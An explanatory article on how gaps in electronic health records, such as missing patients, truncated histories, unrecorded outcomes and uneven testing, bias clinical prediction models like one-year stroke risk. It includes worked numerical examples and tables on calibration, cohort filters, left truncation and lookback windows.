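# Gaps in electronic health records, the bias they cause in clinical prediction models, and whether device data can reduce disparities

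## What does a health record contain, and how does a prediction model learn from it?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record that a hospital, clinic or other care provider keeps of a patient's visits, diagnoses, tests, drugs and notes. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified EHR systems. Researchers train clinical prediction models on these records to estimate the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition, or will have an outcome such as a stroke within the year or a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

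Health records are created when people receive care, so people who get little care have little data in them, and a model trained on those records may predict badly for them. One proposed remedy is device data, which wearables, home monitors, implants and bedside sensors collect continuously or at frequent intervals, whether or not the patient has an appointment. How much device data can help depends on where the gaps in the records are and how each gap affects a model.

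### How a record comes into being

Suppose a woman goes to a clinic with palpitations. A nurse enters her weight and blood pressure. The doctor types a note, orders a blood test and an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), and prescribes a drug. Someone adds diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for billing, and the laboratory result arrives later. Her neighbor, who has the same palpitations but stays at home, adds nothing to any database. The FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024), guidance from the US drug regulator, gives the basic rule that a record arises only when a patient interacts with the health care system.

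The data that do reach the record vary in quality. As Gianfrancesco and Goldstein (2021) explain in *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research*, EHR software was developed for billing, scheduling and clinical record keeping, and research came later. Diagnosis codes in particular have high specificity and low sensitivity. A patient who has the code for a disease probably has the disease, but a missing code is much weaker evidence that she doesn't. Some of what the codes omit is in the free text of the notes, and software has to extract it before a model can use it.

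Claims data, the other large source, are insurers' records of billed care, with a row for each bill rather than for each encounter, as in an EHR. They cover every provider that bills the patient's plan but lack clinical detail. *Characterization of bariatric surgery and outcomes using administrative claims data* lists weight, blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar control among the missing information. Patients who change insurers when they change jobs disappear from the old plan's claims, but their hospital continues to add to their EHR. If they instead change hospitals and keep their insurer, their claims record continues but the old hospital's EHR no longer captures their care. Researchers use "continuity" to mean the share of a patient's care that one EHR system captures. Neither source reliably captures over-the-counter drugs, vaccinations at work, or treatment that patients pay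 for themselves to keep it private.

### Building a model of one-year stroke risk

Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Evidence Routing for Incident Risk Prediction from Multimodal Longitudinal EHRs*, write the general task as

$$\hat{p} \approx P\big(Y(t^*+h)=1 \mid X^{(\le t^*)}\big)$$

Here $t^*$ is the index date, the moment of prediction; $h$ is the horizon, or how far ahead the model predicts; $X$ is everything on record up to the index date; and $Y$ is 1 if the disease appears within the horizon. For one-year stroke risk, $h$ is a year. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) sets up this task and 13 others on the records of about 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York.

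The first step was to define the cohort, the people for whom the model will predict. A patient is included if their record shows a risk factor for stroke: hypertension, high cholesterol, heart disease, diabetes, obesity, sickle cell disease, an earlier stroke or a transient ischemic attack (a brief blockage that clears by itself). Restricting the cohort this way makes the task harder and closer to clinical use. It may also exclude people whose high blood pressure has never been measured.

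The index date is a later encounter, and the model may not use any data recorded after it. Using such data causes leakage, in which the inputs reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict. To guard against leakage, *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) set the index date exactly 12 months before the first recorded cancer diagnosis and discarded everything from that date on, so that early symptoms and diagnostic scans could not reveal the diagnosis. This works for research, but a clinic cannot count back from a diagnosis that has not happened yet. An index date tied to a visit is closer to how a doctor would use the model.

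The lookback window is the stretch of history from which the inputs come. At Columbia it ran from the patient's first entry in the database to the index date, so it could be twenty years for one patient and little more than two for another. The team required at least two years of observation before the index date and dropped patients with no data in the window. A rule that admits only patients with certain data is called a completeness filter. The cancer model required at least five recorded conditions before the index date. *MedGate-Fusion* (2026), which built a stroke model on Canadian primary care records, reduced 808,921 observations to 102,736 "high-quality encounters".

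Researchers must then convert each patient's history into a row of numbers. Jeanselme and colleagues' simplest baseline used the patient's age and a count of each kind of event. A fuller version added sums, minimums and maximums over the last 1, 7, 30 and 365 days and over the whole history. For example, a patient with three hypertension codes, a highest systolic pressure of 168 and no code for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) would have 3, 168 and 0 in the corresponding columns.

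The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. In this task, it is 1 if an emergency or inpatient visit within a year of the index date has an ICD code beginning with I63, which denotes ischemic stroke (a blocked artery in the brain). Otherwise it is 0, even if another hospital treated the patient for a stroke. An outcome's observability is the probability that it appears in the record if it occurred, so lower observability means more strokes are labeled 0.

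The team randomly assigned 60% of the patients to fitting the models, 10% to tuning their settings and 30% to testing. Fitting a logistic regression, the most familiar kind of model, means finding a weight for each column so that the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A weight of 1.6 on a yes-or-no column for atrial fibrillation would multiply a patient's predicted odds of stroke by about five, since $e^{1.6} \approx 5$. The benchmark also covered six foundation models, which are neural networks trained on millions of unlabeled records and then adapted to a task. They beat the simpler methods on many tasks but gained little on stroke, which fewer than 1% of the cohort had.

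The held-back patients come from the same hospital, with the same habits of testing and coding. If the hospital's data miss a third of strokes, the test set has the same gap, so it won't be visible in the model's score. Using the model at another institution is a harder test. When Jeanselme and colleagues used a model pretrained on Stanford's records at Columbia, it did consistently worse than the same model pretrained on Columbia's own records. Columbia patients averaged 118 days a year with a recorded event, compared with 29 in a sample from Stanford.

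### How to score the predictions

The most common score for a prediction model is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. For example, a model might predict stroke risks of 8% and 2% for two patients who later have a stroke, and 3%, 1.5% and 1% for three who don't. Pairing each stroke patient with each stroke-free patient gives six pairs. The 8% patient outranks all three stroke-free patients and the 2% patient outranks two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

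Haris, Romer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 stroke models in *Prediction models for incident stroke in the community* and found only two with enough good data to pool. Both had a pooled AUROC of about 0.71. *MedGate-Fusion* reached 0.848, but that does not make it the better model, because AUROC depends heavily on who is in the cohort. Patients are easier to rank by risk when the cohort mixes healthy thirty-year-olds with sick eighty-year-olds.

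AUROC also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are the right size. If all five risks above were multiplied by five, the ranking would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the first patient would appear to have a 40% chance of a stroke. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often outcomes occur, would reveal this error. If a model gives 1,000 people a risk of 2% and about 20 of them have strokes, it is well calibrated for them. If 40 do, the model has predicted only half their actual risk, and a doctor who treats patients above some risk threshold will leave people untreated who should have had the drug. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore lists calibration, discrimination (what AUROC measures) and clinical utility as the properties to check. Only 43% of the studies that Haris and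 colleagues reviewed reported calibration.

The make-up of the training data alone can make a model poorly calibrated. In *Towards stroke prediction using electronic health records*, Teoh (2018) trained neural networks on about 8,000 records from a Japanese hospital. According to Haris and colleagues' review, a third of those patients had strokes. A model fitted to such a sample will overstate risk in an ordinary clinic unless someone corrects it.

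Sensitivity and the false-negative rate depend on the cut-off for flagging a patient as high-risk, so neither means much without it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients will have a stroke, and the model flags the 1,000 patients with the highest predicted risk, including 60 of those 100. Its sensitivity, the share of strokes it flagged, is 60%, and its false-negative rate, the share it missed, is 40%. Flagging 2,000 patients would catch more strokes but also raise more false alarms.

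### What a blank can mean

Atrial fibrillation lets clots form in the heart and raises the risk of ischemic stroke about fivefold, according to *Exploring nurse- and allied health professional-led opportunistic atrial fibrillation screening*. A model that predicts stroke therefore needs data on who has it. Suppose three patients have no code for atrial fibrillation. One had a normal ECG last month, another has never had an ECG, and the third was diagnosed by a cardiologist across town whose records the hospital does not hold. Most simple pipelines build a table of counts, in which all three patients get a zero, meaning no atrial fibrillation.

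Many people have undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. In *Contemporary prevalence estimates of undiagnosed and diagnosed atrial fibrillation*, Turakhia, Guo and colleagues (2023) estimated how many by using claims for people who were diagnosed only after a stroke or a similar clot. They estimated that 11% of US cases in late 2015 were undiagnosed if the condition had been present for a year before diagnosis, and 23% if it had been present for two years, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed duration. The study also found, without modeling, that 43% of the people diagnosed after a stroke had had an ECG in the preceding year, compared with 50% of those diagnosed in the ordinary way. Those diagnosed after a stroke had also made fewer outpatient visits.

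In a hypothetical example, two neighborhoods each have 10,000 people with a zero for atrial fibrillation in their records, and the rest of their data is alike. The yearly risk of stroke is 1% without the condition and 5% with it. Undiagnosed atrial fibrillation affects 200 of these people in the east, where ECGs are routine, and 1,000 in the west, where there is less testing. The expected number of strokes in a year is therefore 108 in the east and 140 in the west. A model trained on both neighborhoods predicts 124 for each because their recorded data is the same. The predicted total is correct, so the model's overall calibration looks perfect even though it underestimates the risk in the west.

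Statisticians sort missing data into three types by what the absence depends on. Let $M$ be 1 when a value is missing, $X$ the data on record and $Y$ the values not on record. Data are missing completely at random when $P(M \mid X,Y)=P(M)$, as when a courier drops a rack of blood tubes and the loss has nothing to do with the patients. They are missing at random, a confusing name, when $P(M \mid X,Y)=P(M \mid X)$, meaning the absence depends only on data in the record. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein give the example of a clinic that measures body mass index (BMI) less often in men than in women. Because sex is on record, the measured men can be used to estimate BMI for the unmeasured men. Data are missing not at random when the absence depends on the missing value. If staff seldom weigh patients who look underweight, the measured patients are heavier than the rest, and filling the blanks with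 their average makes thin patients appear to have a normal weight.

The last two types can look identical in the data, because telling them apart requires the missing values. Knowing how the clinic works helps. The FDA lists four possible histories for a missing laboratory result: nobody ordered the test, someone ordered it but nobody carried it out, the result never reached the database, or it reached the database but was unreadable or lost in processing. A missing diagnosis is harder to recognize than a missing laboratory result, because few records have a field to show that nobody has looked for the condition, so the blank does not register as missing.

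### Performance gaps and health disparities

The model in the two-neighborhood example has a performance gap, meaning it predicts less well for one group than for another. Jeanselme and colleagues measure such gaps by computing a score like AUROC for each group and for everyone outside it, then taking the largest difference. Missing data affects this measurement too, since race is absent for 62% of the Columbia patients. A health disparity, by contrast, is a difference between groups in health itself or in the care they receive, usually one that harms a disadvantaged group.

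Closing a gap in a model's sensitivity between two groups does not necessarily reduce the disparity in their health. Two hypothetical groups each have 10,000 people, with 100 strokes a year in group A and 200 in group B. A model with a sensitivity of 60% in both groups flags 60 of the future strokes in A and 120 in B, and a drug prevents a third of strokes in those who take it. Everyone flagged in A takes the drug, which prevents 20 strokes and leaves 80. In B, only half of those flagged can afford it or get to the pharmacy, so it also prevents 20 strokes and leaves 180. The groups are still 100 strokes apart, and B's rate has gone from 2 times A's to 2.25 times.

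A health disparity can also shrink while a model's performance gap grows. If a free blood-pressure program in group B's neighborhood cut the group's strokes from 200 to 120 with no model involved, a model trained on earlier years would still predict 200. It would then be badly calibrated for B but still well calibrated for A. A developer can also close a performance gap by making the model worse for the group it served well, which benefits neither group.

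So even if a model predicts equally well across groups, only a study of what happened to patients after clinicians began using it can show whether it made their health more equal. Jeanselme and colleagues state that their benchmark does not measure effects on clinical decisions, and Haris and colleagues found no such study for any of the 80 stroke models.

### Where the gaps enter

Four kinds of gap can arise, each at a different step in the pipeline. Missing people have no encounters, or too few to pass the filter, so they never enter the cohort. Patients with missing history are in the cohort, but their lookback windows contain only part of their care and may omit, for example, a diagnosis made across town. Missing outcomes make the labels wrong, so the model is trained on a patient who had a stroke as though he had not. Uneven measurement affects the inputs even for people who are fully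 present in the data. Doctors order more tests for some patients than for others, so the recorded results reflect doctors' decisions as well as patients' health.

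## Who is missing from the records?

A model can learn from a person only if she needs and seeks care, gets it from a provider whose records the researchers use, and has a record that meets the study's inclusion rules. Researchers can count the records they exclude under those rules, but they need an outside source, such as a census, to find people who have no record in their data.

### Needing and seeking care

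The US Census Bureau surveys households whether or not anyone in them has seen a doctor. Its *Partnership* page describes a project with the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) that links patients' EHRs to the Bureau's restricted data on individuals. Researchers no longer have to guess a patient's circumstances from her neighborhood once the Bureau has matched her to her own census answers. The project's paper on coverage is *How Representative Are Electronic Health Records?* (2026), by Udalova, Limburg and colleagues.

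The Bureau has also published a short account of its work with UNC. According to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Research Finds Electronic Health Records Miss Key Parts* (2026), a report from December, the records leave out people who did not seek care (more men than women), could not get it (such as the uninsured), or did not need it.

Leaving out healthy people makes a population look sicker than it is, while leaving out sick people who can't pay makes it look healthier, so the two errors can cancel out. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 have diabetes. If the local hospital never sees 270 of the healthy adults and 30 of the diabetics, its records show 70 diabetics among 700 patients. That matches the true rate of 10%, but the records give no sign that 30 people with untreated diabetes are missing. PCORnet's *Interactive Population Insights*, which summarizes a large US research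 network's patients in 2025, carries a warning that its figures describe people receiving care and do not measure how common a disease is in the population.

Newsroom America's report doesn't estimate the size of the three groups, but surveys give some idea of how many people have trouble getting care. USAFacts' *How many people skip medical treatment due to healthcare costs?* reports that 27.5 million Americans, or 8.2% of the population, were uninsured in 2024, and that more than one in four adults delayed care in 2025 because of the cost. In 2023, according to The Nation's Health, almost a quarter of Hispanic adults aged 19 to 64 were uninsured, compared with 11% of Black, 7% of white and 6.8% of Asian adults.

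Healthcare Value Hub's *North Carolina Survey Respondents Bear Health Care Affordability Burdens Unequally* (2023) describes a survey of more than 1,400 adults in the state. Cost had led 59% of white, 62% of Black and 70% of Hispanic respondents to delay care or go without. These percentages are so far above the national figure that the wording of the question, or the way the survey found its respondents, must have affected them a lot. I would put more weight on the differences between groups, though the difference between white and Black respondents is modest.

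Many people who delay care eventually see a doctor, perhaps in an emergency department, so their records start late. An uninsured man who has a stroke at 58 may first enter the database that day, so his record can't help a model learn what preceded the stroke.

### Reaching a provider whose records are in use

UNC Health, a state-owned system with 18 hospitals, treats around 20% of North Carolina's population over any two-year period. The rest get care elsewhere or get none, and UNC can't tell which from its records. Powers, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Caring for Communities*, compared 2,119,733 UNC Health patients from 2018 to 2022 with census estimates for the state's 2,195 census tracts, which typically have 1,200 to 8,000 residents each.

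The patients' racial and ethnic makeup was similar to North Carolina's. Among patients with a recorded race, 23.7% were Black, compared with 22.7% of the state's population, and 71.5% were white, compared with 72.9%. The relative differences were larger for smaller groups. Asian people made up 2.4% of patients and 3.0% of the state, while American Indians and Alaska Natives made up 2.2% of patients and 1.3% of the state. Hispanic people made up 8.2% of patients with a recorded ethnicity and 9.4% of the state.

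Geography made a bigger difference. The system had patients from almost every tract, but nearly half of the tracts had fewer than 200 patients each, under 5% of their residents. The team ranked tracts by the Area Deprivation Index, a measure of neighborhood disadvantage. The least and most deprived quarters together accounted for 56.1% of patients but 47.6% of the state's population, so the system saw proportionally fewer people from neighborhoods in the middle.

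That result conflicts with the common assumption that hospital records always underrepresent the poor. Powers and colleagues suggest that it reflects where UNC Health has its clinics and a financial assistance program that makes the system a safety net for people who can't pay. A private system without such a program could easily have a different pattern. *External Validity of Electronic Health Record Studies of Cancer Patients* (Jin, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) describes the cancer patients at Sutter Health, a California hospital system, as generally representative. However, 71.1% of them were non-Hispanic white, compared with 65.2% in the underlying population, and 38.8% paid with Medicare, compared with 28.8%.

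Matching a state's racial mix is a weak test of whether records are representative. If UNC Health treated only insured patients, its records could still match the state's proportions of Black and white residents. Linking data on individuals can rule this out, but comparing tracts can't, because it infers each patient's circumstances from her address. Powers and colleagues also counted only patients with at least two encounters 30 or more days apart, which excluded anyone who came once and never returned.

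Coverage can also vary within a single county. Duke SSRI's *Using Electronic Health Records to Understand the Population of Local Children* reports that the children in a large health system's records were demographically similar to the children of Durham, North Carolina. But the share of children captured varied with the characteristics of their census tract, and the researchers advise adjusting for this.

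### When almost everyone is on the register

Patients registered with an English general practice stay on its list whether or not they visit. This nearly removes the first two gates, but it also leaves too many people on the lists, a problem that American hospital records seldom have.

In *Estimating households and populations from primary care electronic health records*, Wilk, Harper and colleagues (2025) counted 2,130,965 people registered with practices in north-east London on the day of the 2021 census. The census counted 1,990,087, so the records overcounted by 7.1%, and by more for men than for women. The most likely explanation is that some people had moved away without telling their practice. Wilk and colleagues note that frequent moves make the population harder to estimate.

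To remove the surplus, the team dropped everyone who hadn't seen a GP in the past 12 months, but the count then fell to 11.6% below the census. The rule removed roughly 370,000 people, far more than the surplus of about 141,000, so it must have excluded many residents who were well or hadn't made an appointment.

The two errors affect a model differently. Suppose an area has 10,000 residents and 100 strokes a year, a true rate of 1%. With London's overcount, the register lists 10,710 people. The practice wouldn't hear about strokes among the 710 who have left, so the rate appears to be 0.93%. A model trained on this register would underestimate the risk for people with little in their records, because some of the people listed that way have moved away. The 12-month rule leaves 8,840 people. If the 1,160 residents it removes have only 4 of the 100 strokes, the rate among the rest is 96 in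 8,840, or 1.09%, and the model has no examples of people who stay away from the doctor.

Overcoverage is usually easier to repair than undercoverage. The surplus people have rows in the database, and another source, such as a death register or change-of-address records, may identify them. People missed through undercoverage have no rows to check. At best, researchers can learn from outside sources how many people are missing and what they are like, and perhaps give similar patients in the database more weight to compensate.

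### Passing the study's inclusion rules

People who pass the first two gates can still be excluded when researchers clean the data. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (2025) tested 19 common filters, one at a time, on about 12 million people in four databases. Two of the databases belong to medical centers, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Columbia in New York. The other two, All of Us in the United States and UK Biobank, are research programs that enroll volunteers. The table shows the share of people who remained after some of the filters.

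| Filter | Cedars-Sinai | Columbia | All of Us | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diagnosis | 41% | 72% | 89% | 93% |
| A diagnosis at age 18 or over | 40% | 60% | 88% | 46% |
| At least one outpatient visit | 73% | 41% | 100% | 46% |
| Observed for at least 1 week | 56% | 70% | 2% | 44% |
| Observed for at least 2 years | 38% | 54% | 1% | 44% |
| Observed for at least 6 years | 18% | 44% | 1% | 43% |

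Requiring a long observation period excludes many patients. Columbia's stroke task, described earlier, required two years of history before the index date. A similar rule removes nearly half of Columbia's patients and more than three in five of Cedars-Sinai's before any other criterion applies.

Some of the figures reflect the database more than the patients. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a filter for adults should keep everyone, but it keeps only 46%. The filter requires a diagnosis with an age attached, which is probably available only for participants whose GP records the project has linked. In All of Us, nearly everyone has an outpatient visit, but only 2% have an observation period of a week or more, almost certainly because of how the database stores observation periods. A researcher who copied a two-year rule from one database to another could lose 99% of the cohort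 without learning anything about those patients' care.

At both medical centers, the filters removed patients of unknown race or ethnicity at the highest rate. This may be because staff fill in these fields over several visits, so the fields stay blank for patients who come only once or twice. Among patients whose race is known, 16 of the 19 filters at Cedars-Sinai removed Black patients at a significantly higher rate than white patients, and the gap between white patients and every other racial group widened as the required observation period grew longer. At Columbia, American Indian and Alaska Native patients had the highest removal rate under 18 of the 19 filters, and Black patients had the second highest under 16. In All of Us, the filters removed most groups at similar rates, though the observation rules removed a noticeably larger share of Asian participants.

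The number of significant filters doesn't show how large these differences are. The test compares a group's share before and after filtering, counting only that group and white patients. Cedars-Sinai has 373,130 Black and 1,992,336 white patients, so Black patients are 15.77% of the two groups combined. Suppose a filter kept 40% of the white patients and 39.5% of the Black patients. The share would fall to 15.61%, which hardly matters for training a model, but with over 900,000 patients left, it would be more than four standard errors from the expected value. The count of 16 out of 19 therefore shows that the losses consistently ran in one direction, but they could be small or large. The paper sensibly recommends that researchers publish each group's numbers before and after filtering.

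All of Us isn't a cross-section of the country either, despite the closer agreement between groups in its data. Its participants are volunteers, and although about 80% come from groups that research has underrepresented, they are older and more often female than American adults overall. *Heterogeneous associations of socioeconomic status with metabolic disease* reports a mean age of 51.6 in All of Us and 41.2 in NHANES, a nationally representative health survey, with women making up 64.0% and 51.9% of participants. Part of the age gap may be due to timing, since the NHANES data go back to 1999.

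Counting who is lost does not establish what happens to a model. Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria and Their Impact*, took that further step with a national collection of COVID-19 records from more than 70 US institutions. They wanted to predict which hospitalized adults would die in hospital, and they built the cohort in every combination of several defensible choices:

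- whether a positive laboratory test or a diagnosis code identifies a COVID-19 patient
- whether to find hospital stays by searching for words such as "inpatient" or by using the database's own variable
- whether the positive test may come up to 7 or up to 10 days before admission
- whether to drop stays that have no exact admission time

Four choices with two options each give 16 cohorts. Two more choices, whether to require a provider identifier and whether to require a location identifier, raise the number to 64. The cohorts differed in age, sex, race, ethnicity and survival, although everyone in them came from the same source.

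The team then trained models on some cohorts and tested them on others. Of the first four choices, the one about admission times affected AUROC the most. Exact times are useful because the model uses the first 48 hours of the stay, and without them the researchers have to count from midnight to midnight. But whether a time is missing may well depend on the hospital's software, in which case requiring one could exclude most of a hospital's patients at once. Requiring a provider identifier also had a significant effect in the larger set of cohorts.

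These choices affected performance differently by gender, race and ethnicity. The importance of each choice varied with the type of model and the method of analysis, so the study doesn't offer one rule that is fairest for everybody. Some of the differences in AUROC may also come from who was in the test cohorts. Still, a developer who reports one cohort has usually picked one of many reasonable versions of it, and the performance gap between groups might have been wider or narrower in another.

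### When a skewed sample harms a model

A badly unrepresentative sample can still train a good model. In a hypothetical example, group A is 10,000 adults with steady access to care, and group B is 10,000 adults without it. High blood pressure affects 20% of group A and 50% of group B. In both groups, the yearly risk of stroke is 1% without high blood pressure and 3% with it. A hospital's training data contain 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B.

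The model learns risks of 1% and 3%, as it would from any other mixture of the two groups. Applied to everyone, it correctly predicts 140 strokes in A and 200 in B. The sample misrepresents how common high blood pressure is, but the model uses only the relation between blood pressure and stroke, which is the same for everyone.

Now suppose that people in group B with high blood pressure have a 6% risk of stroke, because fewer of them get treatment. The training data contain 1,800 people from A with high blood pressure, who have 54 strokes, and 500 from B, who have 30. If the model has no input that distinguishes the groups, it learns the average risk, which is 84 strokes in 2,300 people, or 3.65%.

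| Training data | Learned risk with high blood pressure | Predicted strokes in A (true: 140) | Predicted strokes in B (true: 350) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 from A, 1,000 from B | 3.65% | 153 | 233 |
| 5,000 from each | 5.14% | 183 | 307 |

The model misses a third of the strokes in B and is only slightly off for A. Balancing the sample makes the prediction more accurate for B and less accurate for A, but it is still wrong for both, because one number can't describe two different risks. Fixing the error would take an input that captures the difference, such as whether the patient takes a blood pressure drug, and a model flexible enough to use it.

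The data must then include enough cases from the small group to learn from. With 500 people from B who have high blood pressure, the estimated risk would typically fall between 4% and 8% by chance alone. With 50, the expected number of strokes is three, but one or six would not be unusual, so the estimate could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. Collecting data on more patients from B solves this problem even if most of the sample still comes from A. A database with 90% of its patients from A and 100,000 from B may serve B better than a balanced one with 500 from each.

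More data does not help when people's chance of entering the records depends on the outcome itself, in a way the inputs don't capture. Let $S$ be 1 for people in the training data. As before, $X$ is the recorded data and $Y$ is 1 for those who have the outcome. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y=1 \mid X, S=1) = P(Y=1 \mid X)\,\frac{P(S=1 \mid X, Y=1)}{P(S=1 \mid X)}$$

The left side is the risk the model learns, and the first term on the right is the risk in the population. The two risks are equal when the fraction is 1, meaning that among people with the same recorded data, those who will have the outcome are just as likely as the rest to be in the sample.

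This condition fails for men who see a doctor only when they feel unwell. Suppose that of 100,000 men with identical recorded data, 1,000 will have a stroke within the year. Some of those 1,000 already feel ill, so 40% of the 1,000 are in the records, compared with 20% of the other men. The training data then contain 400 men who have strokes and 19,800 who don't, and the model learns a risk of 2% when the truth is 1%. Data on ten times as many men would make the estimate more precise but just as wrong. Where the sickest people can't get care, the model underestimates their risk instead.

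How much this matters depends on the disease. Most people who have a heart attack end up in a hospital, even if they rarely see a doctor, but someone can live with diabetes or atrial fibrillation for years without a diagnosis. *Generalizability of an EHR network dataset to the United States* compared a nationwide EHR database with a nationally representative sample of hospital stays. Hospital mortality and length of stay were similar for heart attack, heart failure and stroke, even though the database underrepresented Hispanic adults and covered the country unevenly. This is reassuring for models that predict what happens after admission, although similar averages don't prove that risk factors relate to outcomes in the same way in every group. It is much less reassuring for models meant to find undiagnosed disease among people who seldom seek care.

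## What happens when a patient's history is cut short or scattered across providers?

Suppose a cardiologist diagnosed a man with atrial fibrillation when he was 58. He is now 70, and his hospital's stroke model would predict a higher risk for him if its inputs included that diagnosis. The diagnosis may be missing for any of four reasons. The hospital's database may go back only to when he was 63. The cardiologist may work for another health system. The researchers who built the model may have used only the last year of each patient's data. Or the model may accept only his 512 most recent events, all of which are blood tests from a hospital stay last month.

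Researchers can lengthen a lookback window or choose a model that accepts more events, because they already hold the older data. They need a second data source to recover records of care that patients received before the database began or in another health system.

### When the record begins late

Patients who are already ill when a database begins have little or no recorded history. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data*, a study of Japanese hospital records, classified 3,689 cancer patients and found that 54.6% had a first diagnosis dated before their hospital's data capture began. Only 3.1% of these patients had a cancer drug on record within 90 days of that diagnosis, compared with 24.3% of patients diagnosed later. Many in the earlier group had presumably been treated before the database existed, but they would look untreated in a table of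 counts.

Missing early history is called left-censoring, because timelines put earlier events on the left. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* gives the example of a person who had diabetes for years before entering a database and whom researchers mistake for a new case. British GPs can cause the same error when they enter a new patient's old diagnoses at registration. *A Harmonised Approach to Curating Research-Ready Datasets* explains that this makes chronic diseases seem unusually common among people in their first year with a practice. A model trained on such data could learn a false link between changing doctors and developing asthma. To avoid this error, John, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Children and Adults in England, 2000–2025*, treated any ADHD record from the first year of registration as an old case when they counted new ones.

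Hospitals don't have enrollment dates as insurers do, so it can be hard to tell when a patient's record begins and ends. Yu and Zhou (2015), in *Benefits of applying a proxy eligibility period when using electronic health records*, proposed using the first and last months with any recorded activity instead. They deleted data from the records of 6,717 patients with chronic lung disease and tried to recover the original results. Estimates of symptoms, drug use and hospital stays were too low without the rule and nearly unbiased with it. However, they had deleted everything after a certain month, which is the kind of gap the rule detects. The rule would miss the gap in the record of a patient who keeps visiting the hospital for his lungs but sees a cardiologist elsewhere.

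Left truncation is a related problem in which people are missing from the data altogether because they died or had the outcome before they could enter it. *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* (Sondhi, 2021) describes it as common in databases built from EHRs, since patients have to survive long enough to meet the entry criteria. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a hypothetical study that starts enrolling heart transplant patients three years after their operations. A standard survival model fitted to those patients substantially overestimates how long some transplants will last.

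Suppose that 500 frail and 500 robust patients have transplants, and that 40% of the frail and 90% of the robust survive three years. Then 200 frail and 450 robust patients live to enroll. True three-year survival is 65%, but everyone in the study survived three years. Frail patients also make up less than a third of the study, though they were half of those who had transplants.

The usual correction is to count people as at risk only once they are under observation. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the probability of remaining free of the outcome until time $t$ as

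$$\hat{S}(t)=\prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of people who have the outcome at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number at risk just before it. If $n_i$ includes people who haven't yet entered the data, the denominator is too large and the estimated risk too low. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* calls the error immortality bias, because these people count as at risk during years when they could not have died and still been in the study.

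Chen, Knerr and colleagues (2026), in *Analytic Choices Shape Genomic Risk Estimates from Electronic Health Records*, measured how risk estimates change with the date when observation is assumed to begin. They used data on 11,699 participants in eMERGE IV, a US study of genetic risk. Treating everyone as observed from birth, they estimated that 14.9% of people develop coronary heart disease by age 75. Starting each person's observation at their first billing code raised the estimate to 18.8%. But some early codes were clearly spurious, such as ICD-10 codes dated before ICD-10 came into use, and long gaps followed them. When the team started observation at the beginning of each person's latest stretch of codes with no gap of 1.5 years or more, the estimate rose to 22.5%.

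The choice of starting date hardly affected comparisons between participants. Those with a high genetic risk score had 2.13 to 2.24 times the others' hazard of heart disease. In this study, at least, mishandling the start of the record would have damaged a model's calibration much more than its ranking of patients.

Even the correction can fail, because it assumes that when people enter the data is unrelated to how long they will survive. That is doubtful if they came to the hospital because they were getting sicker. Sondhi shows that some estimates need only the weaker assumption that entry time and survival are unrelated among patients with the same recorded characteristics.

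### How far back should a model look?

Using all available history captures more old diagnoses, but makes the absence of a diagnosis harder to compare between patients. A man observed for two years and a woman observed for twenty may both have no heart attack on record, but her record is much better evidence of a healthy heart. Using only the most recent year of records gives both patients the same observation period, but misses a heart attack from three years ago.

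All but one of the cancer risk prediction studies in the scoping review *Artificial intelligence methods applied to longitudinal data from electronic health records* used all the patient history available before the index date.

Simard, Rahme and colleagues (2024), in *Multimorbidity prevalence and health outcome prediction*, measured how much disease is missed by looking back only a short time. They used up to 20 years of administrative data on 1.4 million people over 65 in Quebec, where public insurance covers almost everyone. They found two or more of 20 chronic diseases in 11% of people when they looked back one year, 40% with five years, 55% with ten and 69% with twenty.

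However, longer windows did not always improve prediction. Having two or more of those diseases best predicted death within a year when the team looked back two years, and best predicted who would take ten or more drugs when it looked back seven. An old code, such as one from 2001, may describe a problem that has since resolved. These models reduced each person's illnesses to one yes-or-no variable, so the best windows may differ for a model that uses each disease separately.

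Hardin and Reps (2021), in *Evaluating the impact of covariate lookback times*, used much more detailed inputs. They predicted four outcomes in the year after patients started a blood pressure drug, using four US claims databases and one US EHR database. For each outcome and database, they compared lookback windows of 14, 30, 90, 180, 365 and 730 days with all available history. They repeated each combination ten times, producing 1,400 models. The table shows the largest AUROC difference they found within any one database.

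| Outcome | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.593 (14 days) | 0.631 (all history) |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 0.631 (14 days) | 0.660 (730 days) |
| Stroke | 0.767 (14 days) | 0.782 (365 days) |
| Kidney impairment | 0.675 (30 days) | 0.687 (365 days) |

Hardin and Reps recommend using 365 days of patient history. Models using this window performed about as well as models using all available history. The window is also the same length for every patient, and that much history is more likely to be available at the next hospital that uses the model.

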